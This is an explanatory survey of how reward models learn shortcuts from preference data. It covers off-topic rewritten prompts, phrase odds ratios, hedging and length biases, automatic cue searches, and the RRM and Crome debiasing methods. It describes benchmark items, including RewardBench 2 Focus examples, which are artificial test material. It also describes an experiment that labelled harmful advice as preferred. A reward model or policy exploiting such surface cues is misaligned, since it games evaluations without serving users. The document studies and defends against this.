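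| Breaks one constraint | The Sun always lights one half of the Moon. As the Moon circles Earth, we see more or less of the lit half. The phases repeat about every 29.5 days. | All three |

A reward model can reject the knife answer by counting the words each response shares with the prompt. This requires no information about the Moon or about whether the chosen response is correct. Two randomly selected prompts seldom share many words, so counting them will nearly always identify the chosen response in pairs like this.

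Suppose the cue identifies the chosen response in 99% of pairs. By the same calculation as for bulleted lists, the best score difference for this cue is log 99, or about 4.6, and the average loss falls from 0.69 to 0.06. Each pair that the cue classifies correctly then has a weight of only 0.01. Such pairs may still help correct a reward model that ignores the prompt altogether.

A model can't reject the answer about the order of the phases by counting words, because the answer has the right vocabulary and number of sentences, and even mentions repetition. The model has to detect that the user wanted a cause and a length of time, and that the answer gives neither.

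The response that breaks a constraint is the preferred response from the original Moon example. It answers the question well but has three sentences instead of the two the user wanted, so it can't be identified as the worse response by its topic or facts.

A neighboring prompt can also be too close to the original. Zeng and colleagues list one rewrite that turns a question about why we feel remorse over actions we see as immoral into a question about why we feel guilt over behavior we believe is unethical. A good answer to one would also answer the other. If such a pair got into a training set, the "rejected" label would be arbitrary.

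In Neighbor, the threshold $\varepsilon$ and the manual check protect against this. For training sets too large to check by hand, Park and colleagues and Nemotron-Cascade use a model to check whether the two prompts ask the same thing. That should catch paraphrases, but different questions can share an answer. "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Where does Australia's parliament meet?" would pass as different, though "Canberra" is right for both. A safer check would compare the rejected response with the original prompt.

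### Easy for which model?

In 2023, many models did worse than guessing on off-topic pairs. Guessing gives 50% on LLMBar, since each item has two responses.

| Model | Neighbor | GPTInst | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 20.1% | 28.8% | Park and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32.1% | 44.0% | Park and colleagues |
| AlpacaFarm reward model, trained on human labels | 38.1% | 30.4% | Zeng and colleagues |
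| GPT-4, plain prompt | 64.2% | 76.6% | Zeng and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 79.1% | 86.4% | Park and colleagues |
| GPT-4, detailed prompt | 85.4% | 89.7% | Zeng and colleagues |

GPT-3.5's scores are low partly by design, because the ChatGPT filter used that model. But Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the AlpacaFarm reward model weren't used in the selection, and they also scored below 50%, evidently because they too favored the more polished answer. People found the pairs much easier to judge. Two experts who hadn't built the test agreed on 57 of 60 pairs sampled from LLMBar's adversarial subsets, which include these two.

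As on the Manual pairs, GPT-4 did better with a more detailed prompt: its Neighbor score rose by 21 points when it was given rules that put following the instruction first, along with criteria and a reference answer it had written itself. So some of its mistakes with the plain prompt came from giving weight to the wrong things, not from failing to recognize that an answer was off topic.

By 2025, such pairs were easy for the best reward models. Malik and colleagues built the Focus subset of RewardBench 2 using LLMBar's method. The subset has 495 prompts, each with one normal answer and three off-topic ones, so random guessing would score 25%. One prompt is about the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The rejected responses discuss the bombings' influence on international relations, their long-term environmental effects, and changes in American public opinion. All three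 are about the bombings, so a model can't rule them out by subject alone.

The next table compares scores on Focus and Precise Instruction Following, two subsets of the same benchmark. In Precise Instruction Following, the rejected responses answer the right prompt but break one of its constraints, such as a requirement to end every sentence with an emoji.

| Model | Type | Focus | Precise Instruction Following |
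|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 98.4% | 66.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | Reward model | 96.0% | 45.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Judge model | 92.1% | 54.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Judge model | 86.2% | 41.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge model | 80.5% | 61.9% |

All five models did far better on neighboring questions than on broken constraints. More surprisingly, a reward model with 3 billion parameters beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 15.5 points on Focus but lost by 16.3 points on constraints. If Focus measured general ability to judge answers, Gemini should have won on both.

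The scoring method may explain some of the gap. Malik's team had each judge model either pick the best of the four responses or rate each one from 1 to 10, and reported whichever method worked better. Judges often gave several responses the same rating, which earned only partial credit, whereas reward models rarely produce ties because their scores are more finely graded. The judge models in the table are from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Another possible reason for the gap is that some reward models were trained on pairs made the same way.

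### Did the reward models learn the task or the recipe?

Malik and colleagues noticed that Skywork's training data was particularly helpful for Focus. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, list what the 2024 version contained:

| Source | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Magpie: prompts and responses written by Llama models, ranked by the reward model ArmoRM | 59,539 | 72.6% |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 10.4% |
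| HelpSteer2: responses rated by people | 7,221 | 8.8% |
| WildGuardMix: refusing or complying with harmful and harmless requests | 6,709 | 8.2% |

The Skywork mixture includes all 8,504 pairs from OffsetBias, and 3,062 of them are off-topic. Park and colleagues made the off-topic pairs by adapting the GPTInst recipe, with almost the same instructions for rewriting the prompt. These pairs make up only 3.7% of the mixture, but a small share of hard pairs can account for much of the weight in training. Liu's team trained Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B on this mixture, and the reward model scored 96.2% on Focus.

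Malik's team trained several base models on the Skywork data and on the Tulu mixture, a set of 270,000 pairs in which GPT-4o compared responses from many models. The scores below are for the best reward model from each combination.

| Base model | Focus: Tulu data | Focus: Skywork data | Constraints: Tulu data | Constraints: Skywork data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 71.3% | 93.7% | 35.6% | 37.5% |
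| Tulu 3 8B DPO | 72.3% | 89.3% | 33.1% | 39.4% |
| Tulu 3 8B RL | 72.5% | 86.3% | 35.0% | 38.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 76.0% | 83.4% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 76.2% | 92.3% | 45.0% | 38.1% |

On average, the Skywork data gave a score 15.3 points higher on Focus, but only 1.0 point higher on constraints. What the reward models learned about off-topic answers didn't help them much with answers that stayed on topic but broke a rule. Adding the Tulu data to the Skywork data lowered the Focus score for all five base models, as one would expect if it diluted the useful pairs. A larger model didn't make up for the training data. A 70-billion-parameter Tulu model trained on the Tulu mixture scored only 63.2% on Focus, lower than any of the smaller models in the table.

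Training on the test's prompts is an unlikely explanation. The Focus prompts came from unreleased conversations, and Malik's team checked the benchmark's prompts against 20 common tests, though not against Skywork's training data. Liu's team found about 5,000 prompts in their data that might overlap with the original RewardBench. After they removed the affected pairs and retrained, both reward models' average scores rose slightly.

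The reward models are also unlikely to have learned only to penalize the stronger model's writing. In OffsetBias, GPT-4 wrote every off-topic response, and the chosen responses came from GPT-3.5 or existing datasets. But the Focus responses come from a pool of eight models, and the published method doesn't assign the losing answers to the stronger ones, so penalizing GPT-4's style wouldn't be enough to reach 96%. The reward models more likely learned the real but narrow skill of checking whether a response answers the question in the prompt or a similar one.

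Park's team have more direct evidence that the benefit of training on off-topic pairs is narrow. When they left these pairs out of a judge model's training data, its accuracy on LLMBar fell from 81.4% to 67.2%, while its scores on two other tests fell by less than half a point.

Judge models may learn more from such pairs than reward models do. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the judge improved most on Chat Hard, from 58.9% to 84.2%. Chat Hard is the part of RewardBench that includes the LLMBar pairs, so its test items resemble the training data. But the judge also improved from 69.2% to 91.5% on safety, which is mostly about when to refuse a request. It learned from written judgments as well as labels, and practice in comparing two responses carefully could help with any kind of pair. On MT-Bench, which tests agreement with human preferences, it improved only from 77.8% to 78.9%.

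The Skywork comparison can't isolate the effect of the off-topic pairs because the two mixtures differ in almost everything else. A cleaner experiment would train the same reward model on the Skywork data with and without those 3,062 pairs, then test both versions on answers that drifted off topic by accident. Focus has no such answers, since its off-topic answers all come from rewritten prompts.

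## How do particular words and phrases come to predict which response wins?

If a phrase appears more often in chosen responses than in rejected ones, a reward model can use it to predict which response wins. This imbalance can arise unintentionally. It occurs both in pairs that people labeled and in pairs that models wrote, and can do so even when both responses are on topic and similar in length.

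### Where the associations come from

The most obvious cause is that different models wrote the chosen and rejected responses, so a model's verbal habits can predict which response wins, as GPT-4's do in the data used to train many judge models. Using one model for both responses helps, but it still gets different instructions for each, and that difference can affect the wording.

Puri and Prakash (2026) needed pairs of sound and harmful advice for *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*. They had the model write the harmful answers first and the sound ones in a separate pass, because a model that writes both at once may contrast them by giving each its own style.

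Stock phrases also appear when a model follows the same instructions hundreds of times. Puri and Prakash made a set of 1,000 pairs of medical answers in which both answers were sound and the politer one was the chosen response. One polite answer starts with "Thank you for reaching out" and ends by hoping for quick relief. The polite answer contains an exclamation mark in 41% of the pairs, and the other answer never does.

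In human-labeled data, the annotators' tastes have a similar effect. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, point out that some annotators prefer detailed explanations, some prefer strict refusals, and others prefer refusals that offer a helpful alternative. If one of these tastes is more common among the annotators, its typical wording will be more common in the chosen responses. Oprea and Bâra also measured length in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic with 160,800 training pairs. The chosen response was about 3 words longer on average, and in most pairs the difference was close to zero.

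A dataset's topics can also make particular words predict which response wins. If a dataset has only a few questions about a particular novel, and the characters' names are the right answers to all of them, those names will predict the chosen response in that dataset, even though they don't indicate quality anywhere else.

### The precedent: "not" and "never" in inference data

Researchers ran into this problem years earlier in natural language inference, the task from Joshi and He's experiments of deciding whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers wrote many of the second sentences to fit a given label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) suspected that the framing of this writing task affected the words crowdworkers chose. They called the resulting patterns *annotation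 artifacts*.

In one example, the first sentence describes a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock. In the contradicting sentence, she is "not" taking money for any of them. Adding "not" is an easy way to contradict a sentence. When workers wrote sentences that neither followed from the first nor contradicted it, they often added a purpose; in this case, the woman sells her sticks to help provide for her family.

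Gururangan and colleagues tested how well such habits predict the label by training a classifier on the second sentences alone, using only which words and two-word sequences appeared. The classifier couldn't do the actual task without the first sentence, but it still performed well on the datasets.

A more capable model can learn to rely on the same cue, because few examples count against it. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) looked for "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" in MultiNLI, a large inference dataset. Only 1,521 of 206,175 training examples (0.7%) had one of these words in a second sentence that followed from the first. A model that treats negation as a sign of contradiction will therefore rarely see such a counterexample.

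Which words predict a label depends on who writes the examples and what instructions they follow. In *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian inference dataset, the three words most strongly tied to contradiction were all negations in sentences written by ordinary annotators, but only one of the top three was a negation in sentences written by experts under a different procedure.

### The odds ratio

The usual measure of such an association is the *odds ratio*, which is the odds that a phrase appears in a chosen response divided by the odds that it appears in a rejected one. Suppose a dataset has 500 pairs, and "Great question" appears in 30 chosen responses and 10 rejected ones.

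| | Has the phrase | Lacks the phrase | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 30 | 470 | 0.064 |
| Rejected | 10 | 490 | 0.020 |

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{30/470}{10/490} \approx 3.1$$

A value of 1 means no association, and a value below 1 means that the phrase is more common in rejected responses.

Fisher's exact test checks whether a ratio of 3.1 could be luck by assuming that the 40 responses with the phrase were assigned to the two sides at random. Under that assumption, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur about 0.2% of the time. That looks convincing for a single phrase, but a dataset builder who checks 1,000 phrases with no real association should expect about two splits this uneven by chance. An audit that covers more phrases therefore needs a stricter threshold.

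The odds ratio doesn't account for which responses are paired, but a reward model's loss depends only on differences within a pair. Suppose that in 5 of the pairs both responses say "Great question", so the phrase cancels out. That leaves 25 pairs where only the chosen response has it and 5 where only the rejected one does, a ratio of 5. By the same calculation as for bulleted lists, the best bonus for the phrase is log 5, or about 1.6 points.

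With that bonus, the average loss on those 30 pairs falls from 0.69 to 0.45. The phrase makes no difference to the other 470 pairs, so the average over the whole dataset falls only from 0.693 to 0.679. A rare phrase can have a high odds ratio and still reduce the average loss very little.

### Searching for cues automatically

A dataset builder who counts phrases from a list will only find the ones somebody thought of. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, had a language model propose the candidates instead. Their procedure works as follows:

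1. GPT-4o reads batches of 40 examples without their labels and suggests up to five surface patterns per batch. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. A pattern might be "more than 300 words" or "contains an apology".
2. Another model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the code matches the description, and GPT-4o rewrites it if it doesn't. The procedure also merges near-duplicates.
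3. The code runs on every example. On 70% of the data, Fisher's exact test compares each pattern with each label. To pass, a pattern needs an odds ratio of at least 1.5, at least five occurrences, and a significant result after a correction for the number of tests.
4. The patterns that passed have to be significant again, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5, on the other 30%.
5. Two filters remove patterns that occur in over 90% of a label's examples, which may be part of the label's definition, and patterns that predict the label less than 35% of the time.

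From 625 candidates on MultiNLI, the search returned the ten highest-ranked patterns. They included negation in the second sentence, with an odds ratio of 2.86, and several patterns in which the two sentences share many words. Researchers already knew about both, which suggests that the search finds real cues.

### What the search found in RewardBench 2

Ravuru and Srivastava then ran the search separately on the six subsets of RewardBench 2. The table shows some of the patterns. Its last column gives the accuracy Puri and Prakash measured for a leading reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B.

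| Subset | Significant patterns | Examples (more common in) | Odds ratio | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 163 | More than 300 words (rejected) | 6.39 | 98.4% |
| | | "In summary," (rejected) | 4.94 | |
| Safety | 61 | Refusal phrase after a prompt about personal information (chosen) | 161 | 96.3% |
| | | Apologetic words (chosen) | 25.5 | |
| Mathematics | 4 | "let me help you solve this step by step" (chosen) | 22.7 | 78.1% |
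| Factuality | 3 | Section headings (chosen) | 2.83 | 84.4% |
| Ties | 195 | Harry Potter house names (chosen) | 3.6 | 80.5% |
| Precise Instruction Following | 0 | None of 95 candidates | – | 65.3% |

The mathematics phrase is clearly a surface cue. Offering to solve a problem step by step doesn't make the solution right, but 86% of the responses with this phrase were chosen. The phrase may be a habit of one model that is good at mathematics, in which case it would predict the winner by indicating which model wrote the response.

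Most of the benchmark has three rejected responses for every chosen one, so the baseline for these percentages is 25% rather than 50%. In the factuality subset, 47% of responses with section headings were chosen, nearly twice that baseline.

In Focus, 82% of responses with more than 300 words were rejected. Together with the odds ratio, this implies that only about 42% of shorter responses were rejected. The rewritten prompts may have called for longer answers. A reward model that scores long responses lower would therefore gain some accuracy on Focus without checking the topic, which makes reward models' high scores on off-topic answers harder to interpret. But length alone is much too weak a cue to explain a score of 98%.

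The largest number in the table, 161, is the least precise. In the safety data that Ravuru and Srivastava held out, every response with this pattern was chosen. The formula divides by zero when a phrase never appears among the rejected responses, so the figure probably comes from a standard fix such as adding 0.5 to each count. Its size would then depend mostly on the number of examples. It is safer to read 161 as "very strong" than as six times stronger than the 25.5 for apologies.

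Refusal wording is sometimes a valid signal too. If a user asks for somebody's home address, "I can't share that" may be the correct answer, and a reward model should score it highly. But the model may learn to reward the words themselves and then prefer a refusal when the request is harmless.

The Harry Potter house names show the effect of topic, a pattern Ravuru and Srivastava call topic-specific noise. The Ties subset contains questions with several correct answers, so the house names are probably the correct answers to one of them.

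The search found no surface cues in Precise Instruction Following. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that either there are none or there are cues that a line of code can't express, such as tone and writing style.

The last column doesn't establish a link between the reward model's score and the number of patterns. The model scores highest on Focus and Safety, which have many patterns, and lowest on the subset with none, but Ties has the most patterns and only a middling score. The subsets also differ in difficulty, and the number of significant patterns depends partly on how much data there is. Ravuru and Srivastava didn't test whether any reward model uses these cues. RewardBench 2 is also a test, not a training set, so its cues can inflate or lower a reward model's score but don't show what the model learned from its training data.

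### A cue in the data may go unused

For inference data, Ravuru and Srivastava did check whether models used the cues. They removed the pattern from each example and measured how much this lowered a trained model's probability for the label associated with the pattern. GPT-4o made the edits while keeping the relation between the two sentences. A program confirmed that the pattern was gone, and Qwen3-32B judged the relation without seeing the label. A person reviewed 100 accepted edits, half of them from a second dataset, and found that 94 kept the right label.

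Of the ten patterns, BERT relied on nine and a similar model, RoBERTa, on six. The pattern with the highest odds ratio (10) paired a word like "always" in the first sentence with one like "never" in the second. By the paper's criteria, neither model relied on it.

That last test may have been too small to detect a real effect, because it had only 27 edited examples. The average drop was 7.4 percentage points, almost the same as the 7.9 points for ordinary negation words, which easily passed with 421 examples. On the other hand, this pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so a model would have gained little by learning it.

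A pattern's odds ratio alone isn't enough to predict whether a given model will learn it. In one dataset, a pattern in which the first sentence contains a word like "there" or "is" and the second contains "no" or "none" had an odds ratio of 5.4. BERT relied on this pattern, but it had practically no effect on RoBERTa in 78 edited examples, even though both models had trained on that dataset.

In film reviews, by contrast, words like "excellent" and "terrible" had odds ratios of around 5, but removing them while preserving the verdict changed BERT's predictions by less than 1 point on average. The rest of the review still made the verdict clear. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because such words are part of what a sentiment classifier is supposed to detect. Refusal phrases in safety data may partly work the same way. Removing "I'm sorry" from a good refusal may not change its score if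 the reward model also detects the refusal itself.

### Do reward models respond to wording?

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including three from the Skywork-V2 series and an older one based on DeBERTa. In one experiment, they put the hedge "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before an answer. A reward model that can do the task should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one last.

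All five models preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy at picking a correct answer over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6% when only the correct answer was hedged. Hedging doesn't change the answer, so the wording must have affected the models' choices.

In another experiment, Fein and colleagues collected correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems, averaging about 171 and 184 words respectively, and had a model pad the correct ones to 477 words. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance on the original pairs but often picked the correct solution once it was the longer one. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, were instead more likely to reject a correct solution after padding. Fein and colleagues see this as a possible overcorrection, where removing one association creates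 its reverse.

They also report that reward models favor or penalize responses according to how closely the responses resemble the style of particular language models. One would expect such preferences if different models had written the chosen and rejected responses in the training pairs.

*reWordBench* (2025) tested more kinds of change by altering the inputs of RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, in ways that should preserve either the meaning or the correct ranking. All the top reward models on the original benchmark proved brittle. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which evaluates the training method Crome on the same test, describes large drops in accuracy even after minor edits. Some of the changes are specific to code, mathematics or safety prompts, where particular surface features might mislead a model. The paraphrases were written by models and looked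 reasonable in small manual checks, but some may have changed the meaning, which could account for part of the drop.

These experiments show that reward models respond to wording, but not where they learned to do so. Puri and Prakash came closer to finding out with their politeness pairs, in which the chosen responses were 29% longer than the rejected ones and had 37% more hedging words, such as "may" or "generally". They trained Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B on the 1,000 pairs, then used it to score 799 test pairs in which one response gave sound advice and the other harmful advice.

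Before this training, the reward model's margins had almost no correlation with the difference in hedging between the two responses (0.07, where 1 is a perfect correlation), but afterwards the correlation was 0.26. The model also scored the harmful response higher in 9.5% of the test pairs, up from none, although nothing in the politeness data rewarded harm. The harmful responses in the test contained more hedging, which Puri and Prakash suggest may be the reason.

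They mention that the model may instead have learned to prefer reassuring answers to specific ones, since the polite answers were less specific than the others and the harmful answers in the test were more reassuring. Training on polite pairs in which both answers hedge equally would help separate the two explanations.

### Audits for a dataset builder

Some simple checks can reveal these cues before anyone trains a reward model.

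Following Gururangan and colleagues, a builder can train a small classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones without showing it the prompt. High accuracy is a warning sign, but not proof of a problem, because some faults, such as garbled text, are visible in the response alone.

Restricting the classifier to style makes the result easier to interpret. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this for a benchmark in which the chosen response meets a particular user's stated needs and the rejected one avoids them. Gemini-3-Flash wrote both. One classifier used only the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "but", which carry little information about the topic. Another used only measures like sentence length and punctuation. Their accuracy ranged from 61% to 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

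Ma and colleagues conclude that style doesn't reliably predict which response wins, but the function-word classifier got 65.0% in arts and entertainment, well above chance. The reward models they tested didn't do much better, and four of the six scoring reward models did worse. The comparison is a little unfair because the classifier had trained on other pairs from the same benchmark and the reward models hadn't. The result shows that a usable cue exists, but it doesn't show that the reward models used it.

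The simplest audit compares chosen and rejected responses by their average length and how often certain words appear in them. Puri and Prakash report these figures for their training sets. In the two sets of harmful advice, they deliberately labeled the harmful response as chosen to study what a reward model learns from such data.

| Training set | Tokens: chosen | Tokens: rejected | Hedging words: chosen | Hedging words: rejected |
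|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice | 221.4 | 235.1 | 5.76 | 5.85 |
| Harmful financial advice | 201.8 | 222.7 | 4.40 | 4.53 |
| Politeness | 138.5 | 107.2 | 6.05 | 4.43 |

The harmful-advice sets are fairly well balanced because Puri and Prakash set the length and amount of hedging for each batch without regard to the label. The politeness set isn't balanced, and exclamation marks are an even stronger cue in it than hedges. A reward model that scored responses only by their exclamation marks could get 41% of the pairs right with an arbitrarily wide margin. If it scored both responses equally in the remaining pairs, its average loss would be about 0.41, compared with 0.69 if it did so in every pair.

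Comparing averages can also miss a cue. If the chosen responses are all of medium length and the rejected ones are either very short or very long, their average lengths may match even though length predicts the label. Counting how often the chosen response is the longer of the pair may miss this too, so it is worth comparing the full distributions.

If a reward model depends on stock phrases, its accuracy should change when another model rewrites both responses in different words. Ma and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct rewrite every response in their benchmark. The average word overlap between the two responses in a pair fell from 0.40 to 0.34, but the accuracy of six reward models changed by no more than 2.1 percentage points.

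This suggests that the reward models weren't relying on exact phrases. However, the paper's numbers are inconsistent. One Skywork model's accuracy before paraphrasing is 62.0% in this comparison, but the paper's other results for the same three domains average about 69%. That gap is larger than any change the test measured. Paraphrasing also leaves some cues in place, because hedged or long answers usually stay that way.

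Vagueness and jargon don't depend on any particular phrase, so counting phrases won't find them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) gives instructions for rewriting answers to change one quality at a time. For vagueness, a model first rewrites an answer to touch on many aspects without giving detail. It then rewrites the vague version to be concrete again, at about the same length. Both versions have gone through the rewriter, as in the method of Reber and colleagues.

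Anyone with a trained reward model can test a suspicious phrase by adding it to the rejected responses and rescoring them. If "let me help you solve this step by step" raises the score of a wrong solution, the model is using the phrase. Adding a meaningless sentence of the same length instead would show how much of the increase comes from length.

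## How can a reward model be trained to ignore these cues?

A dataset builder can balance a cue by hand only after finding it, and even an automatic search like UNMASK's can miss cues such as tone. Several methods therefore try to make a reward model ignore cues that nobody has identified. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), short for "robust reward model", keeps the original preference pairs and makes more by moving responses to other prompts, so no new text has to be written.

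### Borrowing responses from other prompts

The method starts from a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. The prompt and the two responses determine the *contextual signal*, which is how much better one response serves this particular prompt. The responses alone determine the *artifact*, which includes length, formatting, stock phrases and any other features that don't depend on the prompt. The label should depend only on the contextual signal, but ordinary preference data isn't always enough to determine whether it also depends on the artifact. If the better answers in a dataset were always longer, a model that rewards quality and a model that rewards length would fit the labels equally well.

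Changing the prompt separates the two. The answer about sharpening a knife has the same length and style under any prompt, but it is only useful under one. Liu and colleagues shuffle the dataset twice, which gives every prompt six responses: its own chosen and rejected ones, and the chosen and rejected ones from two other prompts. Six responses make 15 pairs, of which one is the original and 14 are new. Three rules supply the labels:

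- If both responses belong to the prompt, the original label stands.
- If only one belongs to the prompt, that one wins.
- If neither belongs to the prompt, the pair is a tie.

Eight of the new pairs include one response written for the prompt, which is labeled the winner, and the other six pair two off-topic responses and are labeled ties. The Moon answer with the wrong number therefore beats a perfect answer about knives, and the knife answer ties with a soup recipe.

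Many of these pairs are too easy to be worth training on. The RRM team therefore trained a reward model on the original 700,000 pairs and ran it on a random half of the new ones. This model reads both responses and gives the probability that the first is better, so the right answer for a tie is 0.5. The team kept a new pair only if the model's probability was off by at least 0.2. The final training set had 2.4 million examples including the originals, which means they kept roughly a third of the new pairs they checked.

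### Why the cue loses its value

Suppose a phrase occurs in 10% of chosen responses and in no rejected ones. For each of 1,000 prompts, we then add the eight mismatched pairs to the training set without filtering them.

| Winner and loser | Pairs | Only the winner has the phrase | Only the loser has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |
| Own chosen response beats another prompt's chosen one | 2,000 | 180 | 180 |
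| Own chosen response beats another prompt's rejected one | 2,000 | 200 | 0 |
| Own rejected response beats another prompt's chosen one | 2,000 | 0 | 200 |
| Own rejected response beats another prompt's rejected one | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 9,000 | 480 | 380 |

In the original data, when only one side has the phrase, that side always wins. A model given only this cue would lower its loss by raising the phrase's bonus without limit. In the enlarged data, the side with the phrase wins 480 times out of 860, or about 56%. By the same calculation as for bulleted lists, the best bonus is log(480/380), or 0.23 points. If each tie counts as half a win, the share drops further, to 53%.

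The mismatched pairs are exactly balanced on their own, with 380 on each side. This holds for any feature of a response, even one nobody has identified, because the winners and the losers are each half originally chosen responses and half originally rejected ones.

The filter probably shifts the balance further. A model that scores the phrase highly will mostly be wrong about mismatched pairs in which the rejected response has it, so the filter tends to keep those pairs. In the extreme case, it would keep every such pair in the half it checks and drop every pair in which the chosen response has the phrase. The response with the phrase would then be chosen only 34% of the time. Something similar seems to have happened with length. The chosen response was longer in about 60% of the original pairs, but in the enlarged set chosen responses were shorter on average than rejected ones.

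### Results, and what later teams found

On RewardBench, the added examples raised the average score from 80.6% to 84.2%. Chat Hard rose from 51.5% to 65.6% and Safety from 78.5% to 83.9%, but Reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues suspect that Reasoning had less to gain because artifacts matter less in mathematics and code.

The effect on policies was larger. AlpacaEval-2 measures how often a judge prefers a policy's answers to GPT-4's, and the win rates here are adjusted for length. With best-of-64 sampling, the win rate rose from 40.5% to 62.8%, while the average answer shrank from 2,992 characters to 1,770. For policies trained with DPO on pairs labeled by the reward models, it rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. Leaving out the ties lowered the DPO win rate only to 51.7%, so most of the benefit came from the mismatched pairs.

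Two later papers, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* and *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), retrained RRM as a baseline for their own methods. The table shows how many points the added examples raised or lowered the score in each case. All four rows use the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, but the training data differ.

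| Who trained it | Type of model | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Reads both responses | +14.0 | +5.4 | −4.0 |
| *Causal Rubrics* | Reads both responses | +7.4 | −2.8 | +1.4 |
| *Causal Rubrics* | Scores each response | +10.3 | +3.8 | +3.2 |
| Lu and colleagues | Scores each response | +4.6 | −8.8 | +8.5 |

Only Chat Hard improves every time. It includes LLMBar's off-topic pairs, so part of that gain may come from learning to check whether a response fits the prompt rather than from ignoring artifacts.

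The labeling rules probably caused the losses on safety. An original rejected response that helped with a crime becomes the winner in four of the new pairs because it at least fits the prompt. A safe response and a dangerous one also count as a tie under a third prompt. RRM notes both problems and suggests using a separate safety model to remove unsafe winners.

### The cue can survive among on-topic pairs

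Liu and colleagues make a stronger claim than that the cue loses value. They state as a proposition that training on the added examples leaves no causal arrow from the artifact to the label. Their proof is that such an arrow would contradict the way they built the examples. But consider a reward model that scores responses like this:

| Response | Score |
|---|---|
| Off topic, with or without the phrase | 0 |
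| On topic, without the phrase | 10 |
| On topic, with the phrase | 12 |

This model gets every added example right. In a mismatched pair, the response that belongs to the prompt wins by at least 10 points, and in a tie, both responses score 0. But when both responses are on topic, the phrase still adds 2 points, and training on the original pairs reinforces this. The 56% figure averages over the original pairs, where the response with the phrase wins 100% of the time, and the mismatched pairs, where it wins 50% of the time. A model that can tell the two groups apart can treat them differently. Nearly all the responses that a reward model compares in best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning are on topic, so the phrase would still affect their scores.

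So the proof doesn't rule out a model that uses the cue. The RRM paper tested whether a real model learns such a two-step rule. It put "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 10% of the chosen responses in the training data and trained one reward model with the added examples and one without. It then sampled 8 or 64 responses per prompt from a policy, put the phrase in front of a random 5% to 50% of them, and recorded how often the highest-scoring response had it.

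All the sampled responses answered the same prompt, so this tests the on-topic case. Each of the 64 responses had a 5% chance of having the phrase, so a reward model that ignored the phrase would pick a response with it about 5% of the time. A model that always preferred the phrase would pick a response with it whenever there was at least one, which is $1-0.95^{64}$, or 96% of the time. The model trained with the added examples picked responses with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did. A second experiment, with bold type and an emoji in the training data, had the same result.

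Evidently the model hadn't fully learned the two-step rule, although the rule was consistent with its training data. One possible reason is that a simple preference for the phrase is easier to learn than one that depends on the topic, and the mismatched pairs penalize the simple preference. But the team describe the model as more robust, not immune. The planted phrase is also a fairly easy test, because it was attached at random, regardless of quality. Length and careful hedging often accompany better answers, so these cues may be harder for a model to separate from quality.

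### Changing one quality at a time

Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, adds pairs that are on topic. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, first lists five qualities that matter for a good answer, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites existing answers to change one of these qualities at a time:

- It improves a rejected answer in one respect. The improved version becomes the chosen response and the original stays rejected.
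- It worsens a chosen answer in one respect. The original stays chosen and the worse version becomes the rejected response.

Editing in both directions also balances out some of the rewriter's editing traces.

Crome also uses ties. It takes two answers to the same prompt, places them under an unrelated prompt, and labels them equal. For a tie with margin $m$, the loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\right],$$

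which is smallest when both answers get the same score. After the same kind of filter as RRM's, the training set is about 3.5 times its original size of 60,000 pairs.

The ties under unrelated prompts don't answer the objection, because the two-step rule gives both answers a score of 0. An example in the paper's own appendix largely supports this. In the example, a model has wrongly learned to reward bullet points, and the stated effect of the ties is that it rewards them only if the answer is relevant to the prompt, which is the two-step rule itself.

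The upgraded and degraded answers help indirectly. If the phrase is in both versions, the model can't use it to tell them apart and has to use the quality that changed. This strengthens its reliance on that quality but doesn't penalize the phrase.

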